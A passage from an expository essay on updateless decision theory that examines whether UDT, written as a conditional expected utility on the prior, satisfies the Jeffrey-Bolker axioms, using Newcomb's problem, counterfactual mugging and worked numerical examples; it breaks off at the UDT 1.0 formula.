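# Updateless decision theory and the axioms of conditional expected utility

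## The question and the ideas it rests on

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for making choices under uncertainty. An agent that follows it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its present situation. It judges each response by how well things would go on average if its decision procedure produced that response. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor.

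Conditional expected utility is how well things go on average if a given option is chosen. From the 1960s on, Richard Jeffrey, Ethan Bolker, Duncan Luce, David Krantz, James Joyce and others worked out axioms for it, which are conditions under which a set of preferences amounts to a ranking by conditional expected utility. If UDT ranks options this way, which of the axioms does it obey?

The textbook examples that make the axioms look reasonable concern umbrellas and exams, so we need to check whether all of the axioms are also reasonable for Dai's agent. The agent is a computer program that can read its own source code, and other programs, including ones that predict it, may contain copies of it. Some of its uncertainty is about mathematics, because it does not know what its own code will output until the code has run.

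### Utilities, probabilities and representation theorems

Decision theorists describe an agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how strongly it believes things, and utilities measure how much it wants them. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing after studying is worth 1 to her, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

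The 90% and the 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is defined only when P(A) is above zero. If the student had used the same probability of passing for both options, she would have decided not to study, because for any given exam result she is happier not having studied. An expected utility that uses probabilities conditional on the option is called a conditional expected utility, written E(u | option).

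Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive utilities such as −8 from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4), so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

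This takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put a proof in place of the assumption. They laid down four conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
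- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

They proved that a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some assignment of utilities makes the person a maximiser of expected utility. Such a result is called a representation theorem. They took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but later theorems derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. The best-known theorem for conditional expected utility uses the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, which apply to a ranking of propositions.

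These theorems show only that someone who meets their conditions chooses as if maximising an expectation. They do not show that the agent calculates anything, or that the conditions are reasonable. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since it is unclear why a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Other conditions have little to do with rationality. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, needs events of arbitrarily small probability, a condition he added to make the mathematics work. Preferences also do not always determine a single set of probabilities. Under the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

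For UDT, the converse matters more. An agent that already ranks its options by an expectation automatically satisfies some of the conditions, because any two real numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. The doubtful conditions concern which propositions the ranking must cover and whether the conditional probabilities exist.

### Newcomb's problem

Conditional probabilities work in the student's case because studying helps her pass. But they also reflect connections in which the act has no influence on the outcome. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

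An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
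| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time for each choice the agent might make. Overall accuracy of 99% is not enough, because in a population where 99% of people one-box, a predictor could achieve it by forecasting "one box" for everybody, and its forecasts would have no connection with anyone's choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility, given everything the agent now knows. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility:

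E(u | one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E(u | both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has finished by the time the agent chooses, so the agent's act can't change what is in the box, and the probability q that the million is there is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces an early version of this calculation to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the statement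 "if I were to do A, S would obtain".

After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about who is right. One-boxers argue from the record, in which people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. Since the agent already knows this, two-boxers say, the agent should take both without waiting for her advice. They add that the record doesn't show that taking one box causes people to get the million, just as the greater wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that expensive tickets make people rich.

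Causal decision theorists make one concession that bears on UDT. They can grant that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while they maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. An agent that follows CDT would then like, in advance, to be an agent that does not follow it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat this as a kind of inconsistency in the theory.

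### A predictor that runs a copy of the agent

The textbook's predictor is a demon that scans the agent's brain the night before. Dai's post allows for a cleaner mechanism. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output Y. Any other program that runs S on X will also get Y, and so will one that runs a logically equivalent routine S′, which always gives the same output as S for the same input. A predictor can therefore run S or S′ overnight and fill the box according to the output.

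The agent's choice in the morning does not cause the answer of the night before, but the two cannot differ, just as two working calculators cannot give different answers to 7 × 8. Logical correlation is this dependence between a choice and another fact when both follow from the same or similar computations. It comes in degrees. Dai also mentions routines that agree with S on only some inputs, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time might have an exact copy of the program and a fault that reverses the answer one night in a hundred.

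If the predictor has a perfect copy of the agent's program, the dispute becomes sharper but doesn't end. Conditional on one-boxing, the million is certain to be there, and conditional on two-boxing, it is certain to be absent, so EDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel are unmoved, because an agent who one-boxes would still have been $1,000 better off taking both boxes. But that counterfactual holds last night's output fixed while varying this morning's, which means supposing that one program gives two different answers to the same input. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) avoids this supposition by having the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. An agent that works with conditional probabilities has a simpler method. It conditions on "my program outputs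 'one box'", and if it knows that the predictor has a copy, the prediction follows.

Many other correlations between acts and states don't come from a shared computation, and EDT looks worst in these cases. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who believes this and assigns smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10. They think the probability of cancer is 80% if they smoke and 20% if they don't. Smoking then has a conditional expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so under EDT this person should quit, even though they believe quitting does nothing for their health.

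*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, argues that an updateless agent would smoke because it controls its own source code, whereas the problem requires a gene that has already written part of that code. A commenter objected that redescribing the problem to get the right answer seems like cheating. The objection has some force, because the redescription removes the correlation from the problem without explaining why an agent that believed in the correlation, and ranked options by conditional expected utility, should ignore it.

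### What an updateless agent does differently

In the original Newcomb's problem, UDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. They disagree once the agent can learn something before it acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which the demon threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. An agent that follows EDT pays. It knows that once it has seen the contents, whether the box is full or empty, the prediction will give it no further information, and it will take both boxes for the extra thousand. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. With the 99% predictor, and assuming that its forecast accounts for the agent seeing the contents, the agent expects 11,000 if it looks and 990,000 − 100,000 = 890,000 if it pays not to.

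An updateless agent has no reason to pay. It evaluates its possible responses with its prior, the probabilities it had before looking, instead of first updating on what the open box shows. On the prior, a policy of leaving the thousand behind, whatever the box shows, is worth 990,000, because the predictor is likely to have foreseen it. So when the agent sees the million, it takes only the million. This seems perverse to many people, since the extra thousand is in plain view and free. The defence, in the words of Demski and colleagues, is that UDT picks the action "you would have wanted to commit to".

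LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory in terms of whole policies. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior beliefs. In most everyday problems, this leads to the same behaviour as updating first and then choosing. The two methods can lead to different actions when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in other circumstances.

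Dai left the link between an output and its consequences to what he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and did not formulate UDT in terms of conditional probability. He described how to reason about uncertain mathematics as an open problem. Demski and colleagues instead write UDT as an expectation on the prior, conditional on the agent's own policy giving a certain response. They note that this fits a more evidential conception of decision theory, which does without causal notions. The axioms of conditional expected utility bear directly on UDT only on this reading.

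### Frameworks and rules

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares Savage's theory with the Jeffrey-Bolker one, distinguishes a framework from a decision rule. A framework is a mathematical model of what an agent believes and wants, and a decision rule picks out a choice within that model. For example, two agents facing Newcomb's problem can share a framework and have identical beliefs and utilities, while one follows EDT and the other follows CDT.

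Several decision rules can use the same framework. In Jeffrey's, the agent ranks propositions, and its own acts are propositions that it can make true. EDT selects the act that ranks highest on the agent's present beliefs. CDT can work with the same beliefs and utilities. In Lewis's 1981 version, the agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts. It then evaluates the act under each K and averages the results using the probabilities P(K), which are not conditional on the act. UDT uses conditional expectations, as EDT does, but computes them from the prior rather than from present beliefs.

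Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, regarded the lack of an adequate representation theorem as the main foundational weakness of causal theory. Evidential theory already had Bolker's. Joyce went on to prove a general theorem that supports either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in its formula for expected utility. Proving that an agent's preferences satisfy such axioms therefore cannot show whether it ought to take one box or both. For UDT, we need to check whether its ranking of propositions on the prior satisfies the framework's axioms. We also need to ask separately what else must be true for choosing from the top of that ranking to be sensible, whether UDT chooses one response at a time or a whole policy at once.

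## The axioms for ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey set out his theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Other theories of choice distinguish acts, states of the world and outcomes, but Jeffrey's treats them all as propositions. "It rains", "I take one box" and "the predictor expected me to take both" are all propositions, and the agent has a degree of belief in each and a degree of desire for each.

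We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions that contains "not X" whenever it contains X, and "X or Y" whenever it contains X and Y. It always includes a proposition T that is true in every world and a contradiction F that is true in none. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except F, so it doesn't have to judge how good a contradiction would be.

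The mathematics also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. Broome (1990) explains both terms in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually exclusive members, even an infinite collection. If it contains "the letter comes on day n" for every n, it also contains "the letter comes some day". In an atomless algebra, we can divide any proposition other than F into two more specific ones, neither of which is F.

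Leonard Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these things are. Atomlessness means that every proposition in the algebra can be divided into more specific ones, as the swim can, so none picks out a single world. Even when we run out of differences that anyone cares about, we can still split a proposition according to how some coin would land.

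A simple model is a dart that lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. The propositions are regions of the line, and we treat two regions as the same if the difference between them has no length. We can cut any region in half, so the algebra is atomless. A single point has no length, so "the dart lands at exactly 0.5" is the same proposition as the contradiction.

### Desirability, averaging and continuity

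Jeffrey's name for the value of a proposition X is its desirability, V(X). If there is a utility function over worlds, V(X) is the conditional expected utility E(u | X). For any two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the swimmer assigns a probability of 0.19 to swimming without cramp, which is worth 10 to her, and 0.01 to swimming with cramp, which is worth −20. Then swimming has a desirability of (0.19 × 10 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.2 = 8.5. The −20 is itself an average, which might combine a 0.001 probability of drowning, worth −200, with a 0.009 probability of recovering, worth 0. The calculation uses her probability of swimming, 0.2, but many decision theorists think an agent should not assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating.

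Bolker instead started with a ranking and no numbers. His first axiom, ordering, again requires completeness and transitivity, for every proposition in the algebra except F. Transitivity means that someone who prefers a swim to a walk and a walk to housework also prefers a swim to housework.

The averaging axiom applies to any X and Y that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between each of them and "X or Y". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of a visitor to Los Angeles who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below definitely visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above definitely visiting the Getty.

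Averaging follows from the desirability formula. We can rewrite the formula as

V(X or Y) = V(Y) + w[V(X) − V(Y)], where w = P(X) / [P(X) + P(Y)]

If X and Y both have positive probability, w is strictly between 0 and 1, so V(X or Y) lies strictly between V(X) and V(Y) when they differ, and equals both when they are the same. If X had probability zero, w would be zero and "X or Y" would be as good as Y, which would violate the axiom. So F must be the only proposition in the algebra with probability zero. According to Broome, Bolker defends this by saying that we can leave out anything to which the agent gives no probability. That seems fine for remote fantasies, but it is more awkward for an agent that can read its own source code, because the agent may be able to prove that it will not take an action it is supposed to be evaluating.

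Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but is much weaker. Independence covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportion. In Jeffrey's theory, the visitor cannot choose the proportion in "one museum or the other", because the probabilities she already gives to the two visits determine it.

The continuity axiom applies to a sequence of propositions in which each member implies the next. Let A be the disjunction of them all. If A ranks strictly between B and C, then from some point on, every member of the sequence does too. The same holds for a sequence that narrows down to A, as long as A is not F. For example, suppose a tenant waiting for a cheque prefers "the cheque comes some day" to "I borrow the rent". Then for some number of days n, she also prefers "the cheque comes within n days" to borrowing.

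### How impartiality reveals equal probabilities

The remaining axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to find out from preferences alone whether two propositions are equally probable.

Suppose a woman waiting for a parcel values delivery on Monday and delivery on Tuesday at 10 each, and loss of the parcel at 0. She gives Monday a probability of 0.4, Tuesday 0.2 and loss 0.1. "Monday or lost" then has a desirability of 4/0.5 = 8, and "Tuesday or lost" has a desirability of 2/0.3, or about 6.7. She prefers "Monday or lost" because Monday is more likely than Tuesday, so the parcel is less likely to be lost given "Monday or lost" than given "Tuesday or lost". If the two days were equally likely, she would be indifferent between the two propositions.

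An observer who knows only her ranking can reason in reverse, from her preferences to her probabilities. If she is indifferent between Monday and Tuesday, and also between "Monday or lost" and "Tuesday or lost", then the two days must be equally probable.

Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever third proposition we use. Let A, B and C be mutually exclusive, and suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", it must also be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D", for every D that excludes both A and B. For example, if the test with the lost parcel shows that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, a test with "the parcel comes this afternoon", which she would like even more, must show the same.

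This axiom is hard to find compelling without already believing in expected utility. Jeffrey conceded this, writing "The axiom is there because we need it" in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He justified the axiom by the plausibility of the result he wanted to derive. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, but he thinks that Savage has the same problem. Savage's fourth postulate requires that someone who would rather stake a small prize on heads than on tails would also rather stake a large prize on heads, and the natural explanation for this requirement also appeals to probabilities and averages.

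Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, later described how much impartiality adds. For a proposition X and a number x, xP(X) − P(X)V(X) is a straight line in x, with slope P(X), that crosses zero at V(X). With averaging and some continuity assumptions but without impartiality, we can still find a rising curve for each proposition that crosses zero at one point, and the crossing points still give the ranking. But the curves need not be straight, and a curve without a constant slope doesn't give a single probability. How much a proposition weighs in a disjunction can then depend on how good the alternatives are. Impartiality lets us choose straight lines. Bolker asked whether a condition weaker than impartiality might give an interesting decision theory in between.

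### Bolker's theorem and its weak uniqueness

Bolker proved the underlying mathematical result in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Suppose an agent ranks all the members of a complete, atomless Boolean algebra except F, and the ranking satisfies ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity. Then there are a probability function P and a desirability function V that satisfy the formula above, such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if V(X) is at least V(Y).

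An agent with finite memory can't rank every member of an infinite algebra. Joyce argues that we should read the demanding structural conditions, completeness and atomlessness, as requirements of extendibility. On this reading, the agent's limited preferences meet these conditions as long as we could extend them to a full ranking without breaking the other axioms.

Bolker also worked out which other pairs of functions represent the same ranking. We may replace P and V by

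P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

for any constants such that ad − bc is positive, cV(T) + d = 1, and cV(X) + d is positive for every X in the ranking. With c = 0 this is the familiar freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility. With any other c, the probabilities change as well.

Suppose an agent cares only whether tomorrow is dry. The agent gives "dry" and "wet" a probability of 1/2 each, and desirabilities of 1 and −1 respectively. Let a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2.

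| | P | V | P′ | V′ | P × V | P′ × V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wet | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

On one description, the agent thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely and cares about them equally strongly. On the other, it thinks dry weather is three times as likely as wet, and minds a wet day three times as much as it enjoys a dry one. The product of probability and desirability is the same in both descriptions.

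The two descriptions also rank every mixed proposition the same way. For example, "It is dry, or it is wet and a coin lands heads" has a desirability of 1/3 with the original numbers and 2/7 with the new ones, so both rank it below "dry" and above T, which has a desirability of 0. With c = −1/2 instead, wet weather becomes three times as likely as dry, so the agent's preferences don't even reveal which kind of weather it thinks is more likely.

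Impartiality explains why the freedom takes this form. The parcel test compares the probabilities of propositions that the agent finds equally desirable. These have the same V, so the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ranking doesn't determine how to compare the probabilities of propositions at different levels of desirability.

P becomes unique when V has neither an upper nor a lower bound. The factor cV + d must be positive for every proposition. If V takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, any c other than zero makes the factor negative somewhere, so c must be 0 and d must be 1, which leaves P unchanged. (In the weather example, where V stays between −1 and 1, c can be anything strictly between −1 and 1.) Broome notes that other theories rule out unbounded utilities because those theories let us assign any probabilities to a list of ever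 larger prizes and so construct a gamble with infinite value. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow that construction. But Broome could not find an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded. They must have no best and no worst prospect, but this is also true of some bounded preferences.

Other approaches make P unique without unbounded desirabilities. Joyce suggests starting from two rankings of propositions, one by desirability and one by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Richard Bradley gets a unique P by adding conditional propositions ("if it rains, the match is off") to the algebra.

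An updateless agent doesn't need a unique P if all it does is choose the option at the top of a ranking by conditional expected utility, because every pair of probability and utility functions that fits the ranking leads to the same choice. In CDT, the choice can depend on which pair is used. Suppose that a bet on a past coin toss is worth 1 if the coin landed heads and −1 if tails, that not betting is worth 0, and that each combination of act and toss has a probability of 1/4. CDT and EDT are both indifferent about the bet. The transformation from the weather example raises the probability of heads to 5/8 and makes the bet worth 2/3 on heads and −2 on tails. The bet's conditional expected utility is still 0, but CDT, which doesn't condition on the act, values it at 5/8 × 2/3 − 3/8 × 2 = −1/3 and rejects it. A causal decision theorist therefore needs to know more about an agent than its ranking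 of propositions.

### Savage's alternative

Savage's framework, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), keeps three kinds of object apart. States are features of the world that the agent does not control, and consequences are the things it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, is the function that assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a utility function u and a probability function P such that it ranks each act f by

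U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)), where the sum runs over the states s

The probabilities of the states are the same for every act. P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Savage gets this stronger result because he assumes more preferences. His agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, an assumption that Broome named the "rectangular field". One of these functions yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

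Savage's own axioms make the problem worse. One of them requires that a consequence be equally good in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so to satisfy the axiom we have to describe the consequence as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then the agent must rank an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. In Newcomb's problem, it would have to rank an act that yields the million when the predictor has left the box empty.

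Jeffrey's agent ranks the proposition "I drink lemonade" by taking into account the chance of hot weather given that it does. The agent never has to imagine a coin toss that controls the weather, or any other causal connection that it doesn't believe in. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory. Duncan Luce and David Krantz avoided the problem differently, by letting an act be a function defined on only some of the states.

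### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) turns these complaints about Savage into a general argument. It argues that if an agent is a physical system like any other, a model of its beliefs and desires should meet two conditions. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires it to include only events the agent thinks are genuinely possible.

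Savage's framework separates acts from states, so the agent cannot assign a probability to "I will take one box." Its rectangular field assumption also forces the agent to rank acts it thinks are impossible. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework avoids both problems. It treats "I will take one box" as a proposition like any other, and it leaves propositions with probability zero out of the ranking.

Dai's agent seems to need a rich model, because it reasons about its own output and the prediction in the box depends on that output. A commenter on the essay objected that we can make Savage's framework rich by stretching its terms. An act could be anything that the agent ranks, a consequence could belong to any set, and a state could be whatever else determines the consequence. This might answer the complaint about richness, but it doesn't help with austerity, because the agent would still have to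 rank every function from these states to these consequences.

Austerity is more of a problem for UDT. According to one reply defending the essay in the comments, much of our talk about what would have happened is about the future. Someone who enters room A and then learns that room B held $100 might say "I should have entered B", and the useful part of this is a lesson about the next pair of rooms. Another commenter worried about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. On this account, an austere agent that sees an empty box would get at most $1,000 the first time and would only later learn to do better in similar situations.

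I think the seriousness of this worry depends on whether we count what is possible for the agent before or after it looks. After looking, the agent knows that the box is empty, so an austere model leaves out the worlds where it is full. Those worlds are still possible on the agent's prior. An updateless agent can therefore satisfy austerity without ignoring the full box, as long as we apply the condition to its prior.

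Other commenters questioned the axioms. One asked about events that have probability zero but can still happen, such as a constant of nature taking exactly the value it has. As the dart model shows, the framework has propositions about arbitrarily narrow ranges of values but none about an exact value. Another commenter wanted to describe agents who have circular preferences and later repair them, but Bolker's axioms rule out circular preferences. The reply was that we could keep propositions as the objects of preference and weaken the axioms.

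A more radical suggestion was to do without the representation theorem. We could take the ordinary axioms of probability and add the desirability formula as another axiom, perhaps with V(T) set to 0. This is enough to derive useful results. For example, if V(T) is 0, then V(not X) must be −V(X)P(X)/P(not X), because T is the same proposition as "X or not X". So if swimming is worth 8.5 and has a probability of 0.2, not swimming is worth about −2.1. The suggestion suits UDT well because the designer of an updateless agent can supply a prior and a utility function directly, and so doesn't need Bolker's theorem to infer the agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences. The formula also works on a finite algebra, so the algebra doesn't have to be atomless.

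### Demski's case against utility functions

Abram Demski had argued for the Jeffrey-Bolker framework on different grounds in 2020, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He opposed a view he calls reductive utility, on which an agent's utility function computes a number from a complete description of a universe, down to basic physics. This view has trouble with agents whose understanding of physics changes. People presumably cared about human welfare before anyone had heard of quarks, and it would be odd if they needed a new utility function every time physicists revised their theories. In Jeffrey's framework, the agent can assign a desirability directly to a proposition about human welfare.

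Reductive utility also rules out some preferences that seem coherent. In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button eventually but does not care when. A history of the universe is worth 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. No program can compute this utility from an infinite history, because however many days it checks without finding a press, someone might still press the button the next day.

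The conditional expectations can still be computable. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to nobody ever pressing the button, 1/4 to the first press coming on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. If nobody has pressed it in the first n days, the probability that someone eventually will is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1/9 after three days. This is also the desirability of "nobody presses the button in the first n days", and as n grows it falls towards 0, the desirability of "nobody ever presses it". So the ranking satisfies Bolker's continuity condition here, even though the utility jumps from 0 to 1 for a press on any day, however late.

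A reviewer of Demski's post was not convinced, and gave a different example in which the button goes down on round n if a computer program, chosen at random at the beginning of time, halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of rounds by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision. Moving from worlds to propositions doesn't help here. The reviewer asked how often the utility function would be uncomputable while all the expectations that mattered were computable, and I don't think Demski's example settles that.

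The reviewer also thought the framework provides only a hint of a solution to the problem about physics. A full solution would need a language for stating the propositions and an account of how their desirabilities change as the agent learns.

If the utility of a history can jump at infinity, there may also be no best policy. Suppose that pressing the button on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing a day later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Under UDT, the agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility, but here no such policy exists. Demski responds to this kind of problem by proposing that we settle for a limit on how much the agent loses, instead of insisting on an optimal policy.

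Another objection is that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework derives all probabilities by conditioning a single prior P on propositions. A critic pointed out that people sometimes change their probabilities just by thinking, without observing anything new, and a fixed prior has trouble representing this. This matters more for UDT than for most theories, because an updateless agent keeps going back to its prior, and some of its uncertainty is about mathematics.

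The same critic suspected that the framework tacitly assumes evidential decision theory, since it values acts by conditioning on them. Demski replied that Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, is enthusiastic about Jeffrey's framework. Broome separates the two issues differently, by distinguishing valuation from decision. In his example, twins who think alike face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. As one of the twins, you would be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice, because your twin would probably be nice too, and in that sense being nice is better for you. Broome nevertheless agrees with most people that you ought to be nasty, because your choice doesn't influence your twin's. He thinks Jeffrey's theory is a sound account of how good it would be for a proposition to be true,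 whatever its faults as a guide to action. UDT, when we write it with conditional expectations, uses that valuation to decide what to do.

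## Updateless choice written as a conditional expectation

Dai's 2009 proposal of UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses programs rather than propositions. It treats the physical universe as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm S as a subroutine. The agent may not know which program it lives in, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. The designer also gives it a utility function over their execution histories, the full records of what the programs do when they run. If the designer cares about each program independently of the others, this utility function reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each of its histories.

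When S receives an input X, it considers each possible output Y. The "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution over execution histories, assuming that S returns Y on input X. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai called this last step a placeholder because nobody had shown that maximising expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

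Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short program that calls S("heads") in one branch and, in the other, calls a routine that predicts S("heads"). Paying costs the agent $100 on heads. If paying raises the probability of the favourable prediction by d, it also gains the agent an expected $10,000d on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, S should pay whenever d exceeds 0.01.

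S makes this calculation after receiving the input "heads", and it still counts the tails branch at full weight. Dai's algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the rest. It can ignore any program that neither calls it with the present input nor depends on its output in any other way, but only because such a program adds the same amount to the value of every option.

This is often enough to reproduce ordinary updating. In Dai's second example, someone draws ten balls from an urn, five red and five white, and S forecasts the colour of each ball after seeing the earlier ones. A logarithmic rule scores the forecasts, and S looks for the function from histories to forecasts with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. S's forecast after one red ball affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, where the best forecast for another red is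 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on the first ball would give the same answer.

### Whether mathematical intuition is a conditional probability

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restated Dai's algorithm more precisely. He treats mathematical intuition as a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the world programs have the histories E if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. For each X and Y, the probabilities of all the possible histories must sum to 1. McAllister imposes no other condition, so M need not be a conditional probability.

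Suppose that, whatever the agent returns, M assigns probability 1 to the coin having landed heads for the input "heads" and probability 0 for the input "tails". No single prior can give both results. Under any one prior, averaging the probability of heads over the agent's possible responses to an input, weighted by the responses' probabilities, gives the prior probability of heads. This average must be the same for both inputs, but here it is 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails".

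An agent with this M would update on its input and refuse to pay Omega, so McAllister's formula alone does not make an agent updateless. An agent that follows the formula is updateless if all the values of M also come from one prior by conditioning on "S returns Y on input X", and never on the fact that X was the input.

Dai seems to have wanted something like this. LessWrong's entry on UDT quotes Nate Soares, who recalled that Dai was holding out for an account in which we reason about our possible outputs by evidential conditioning on a distribution that includes logical uncertainty. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches the same form from a different starting point. Some versions of UDT search for proofs that a given policy leads to a given outcome. The paper notes that a version that maximised expected utility instead would evaluate each policy conditional on the logical fact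 that the agent's algorithm outputs it. The problem is that this requires conditioning on outputs the algorithm does not give, whose probability may be zero.

### The formulas of UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues give the conditional version explicitly. An observation o is everything the agent has to go on when it acts, including its memories. They write π for any policy and π* for the one the agent in fact follows. Both of their formulas use expectations on the prior:

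UDT 1.0: π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a)

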